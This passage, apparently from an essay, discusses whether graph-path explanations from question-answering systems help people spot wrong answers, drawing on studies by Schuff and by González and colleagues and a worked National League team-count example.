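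Schuff and colleagues also deleted up to four of the displayed sentences and asked the systems again. This changed 86% of the answers from the version that erases sentences, compared with 77% from the original. They then combined this result with one from a test that deleted the other sentences. The combined score ranked the three systems in the same order as people's rate of wrongly accepting answers. Three systems would match that order by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors better when the answer depends on them.

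The finding that relevant facts a person didn't have can help them judge an answer probably applies to graph paths too, but the size of the benefit may differ. The system that González and colleagues used copies its answer from the passage it displays, whereas RoG and GCR use a language model that may answer from memory. González and colleagues also removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence didn't justify it. That filter would have removed most of OREOLM's published paths. On the other hand, a path divides the evidence into separate facts that a reader can look up, an advantage that participants in these experiments didn't have.

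### Two true facts and a wrong answer

Evidence that sounded right but didn't answer the question caused 60% to 65% of the errors in González and colleagues' experiment. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but the evidence described him only as a Portuguese priest and friar.

Another 30% to 35% involved evidence that shared words with the question. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, for example, the system answered "30". According to the passage, the National League and the American League have 15 teams each, for a total of 30, but many people still accepted the wrong answer.

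A graph path could lead to the same wrong answer:

$$\text{National League} \xrightarrow{\text{part of}} \text{Major League Baseball} \xrightarrow{\text{number of teams}} 30$$

A careful reader looks up both triples and finds that the National League is part of Major League Baseball and that Major League Baseball has 30 teams. Both steps are in the graph, and the path starts at the league in the question and ends at a number of teams. The reader has checked everything they were shown, so they accept the answer.

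The mistake is in how the path connects the facts. The figure of 30 teams is for the whole organisation, but the question asks about one league. A reader could find the error by trying the same path from the American League, which also gives 30. The two leagues would then have 60 teams between them, twice the total on the path, but nothing on the path prompts this test. The path also leaves out the words "15 teams in each league", which gave readers of the passage a chance to correct the answer.

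Checking the explanation for contradictions wouldn't be enough, since these two facts are consistent with each other. Language models' explanations are often consistent too, even when their answers are wrong. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

A second path would help more here. If the system also displayed the National League's own team count, the reader would see 15 beside 30 and know that something needed checking. Similarly, in each condition with evidence in González and colleagues' study, between 20% and 45% of the participants who gave useful feedback asked for more than one source.
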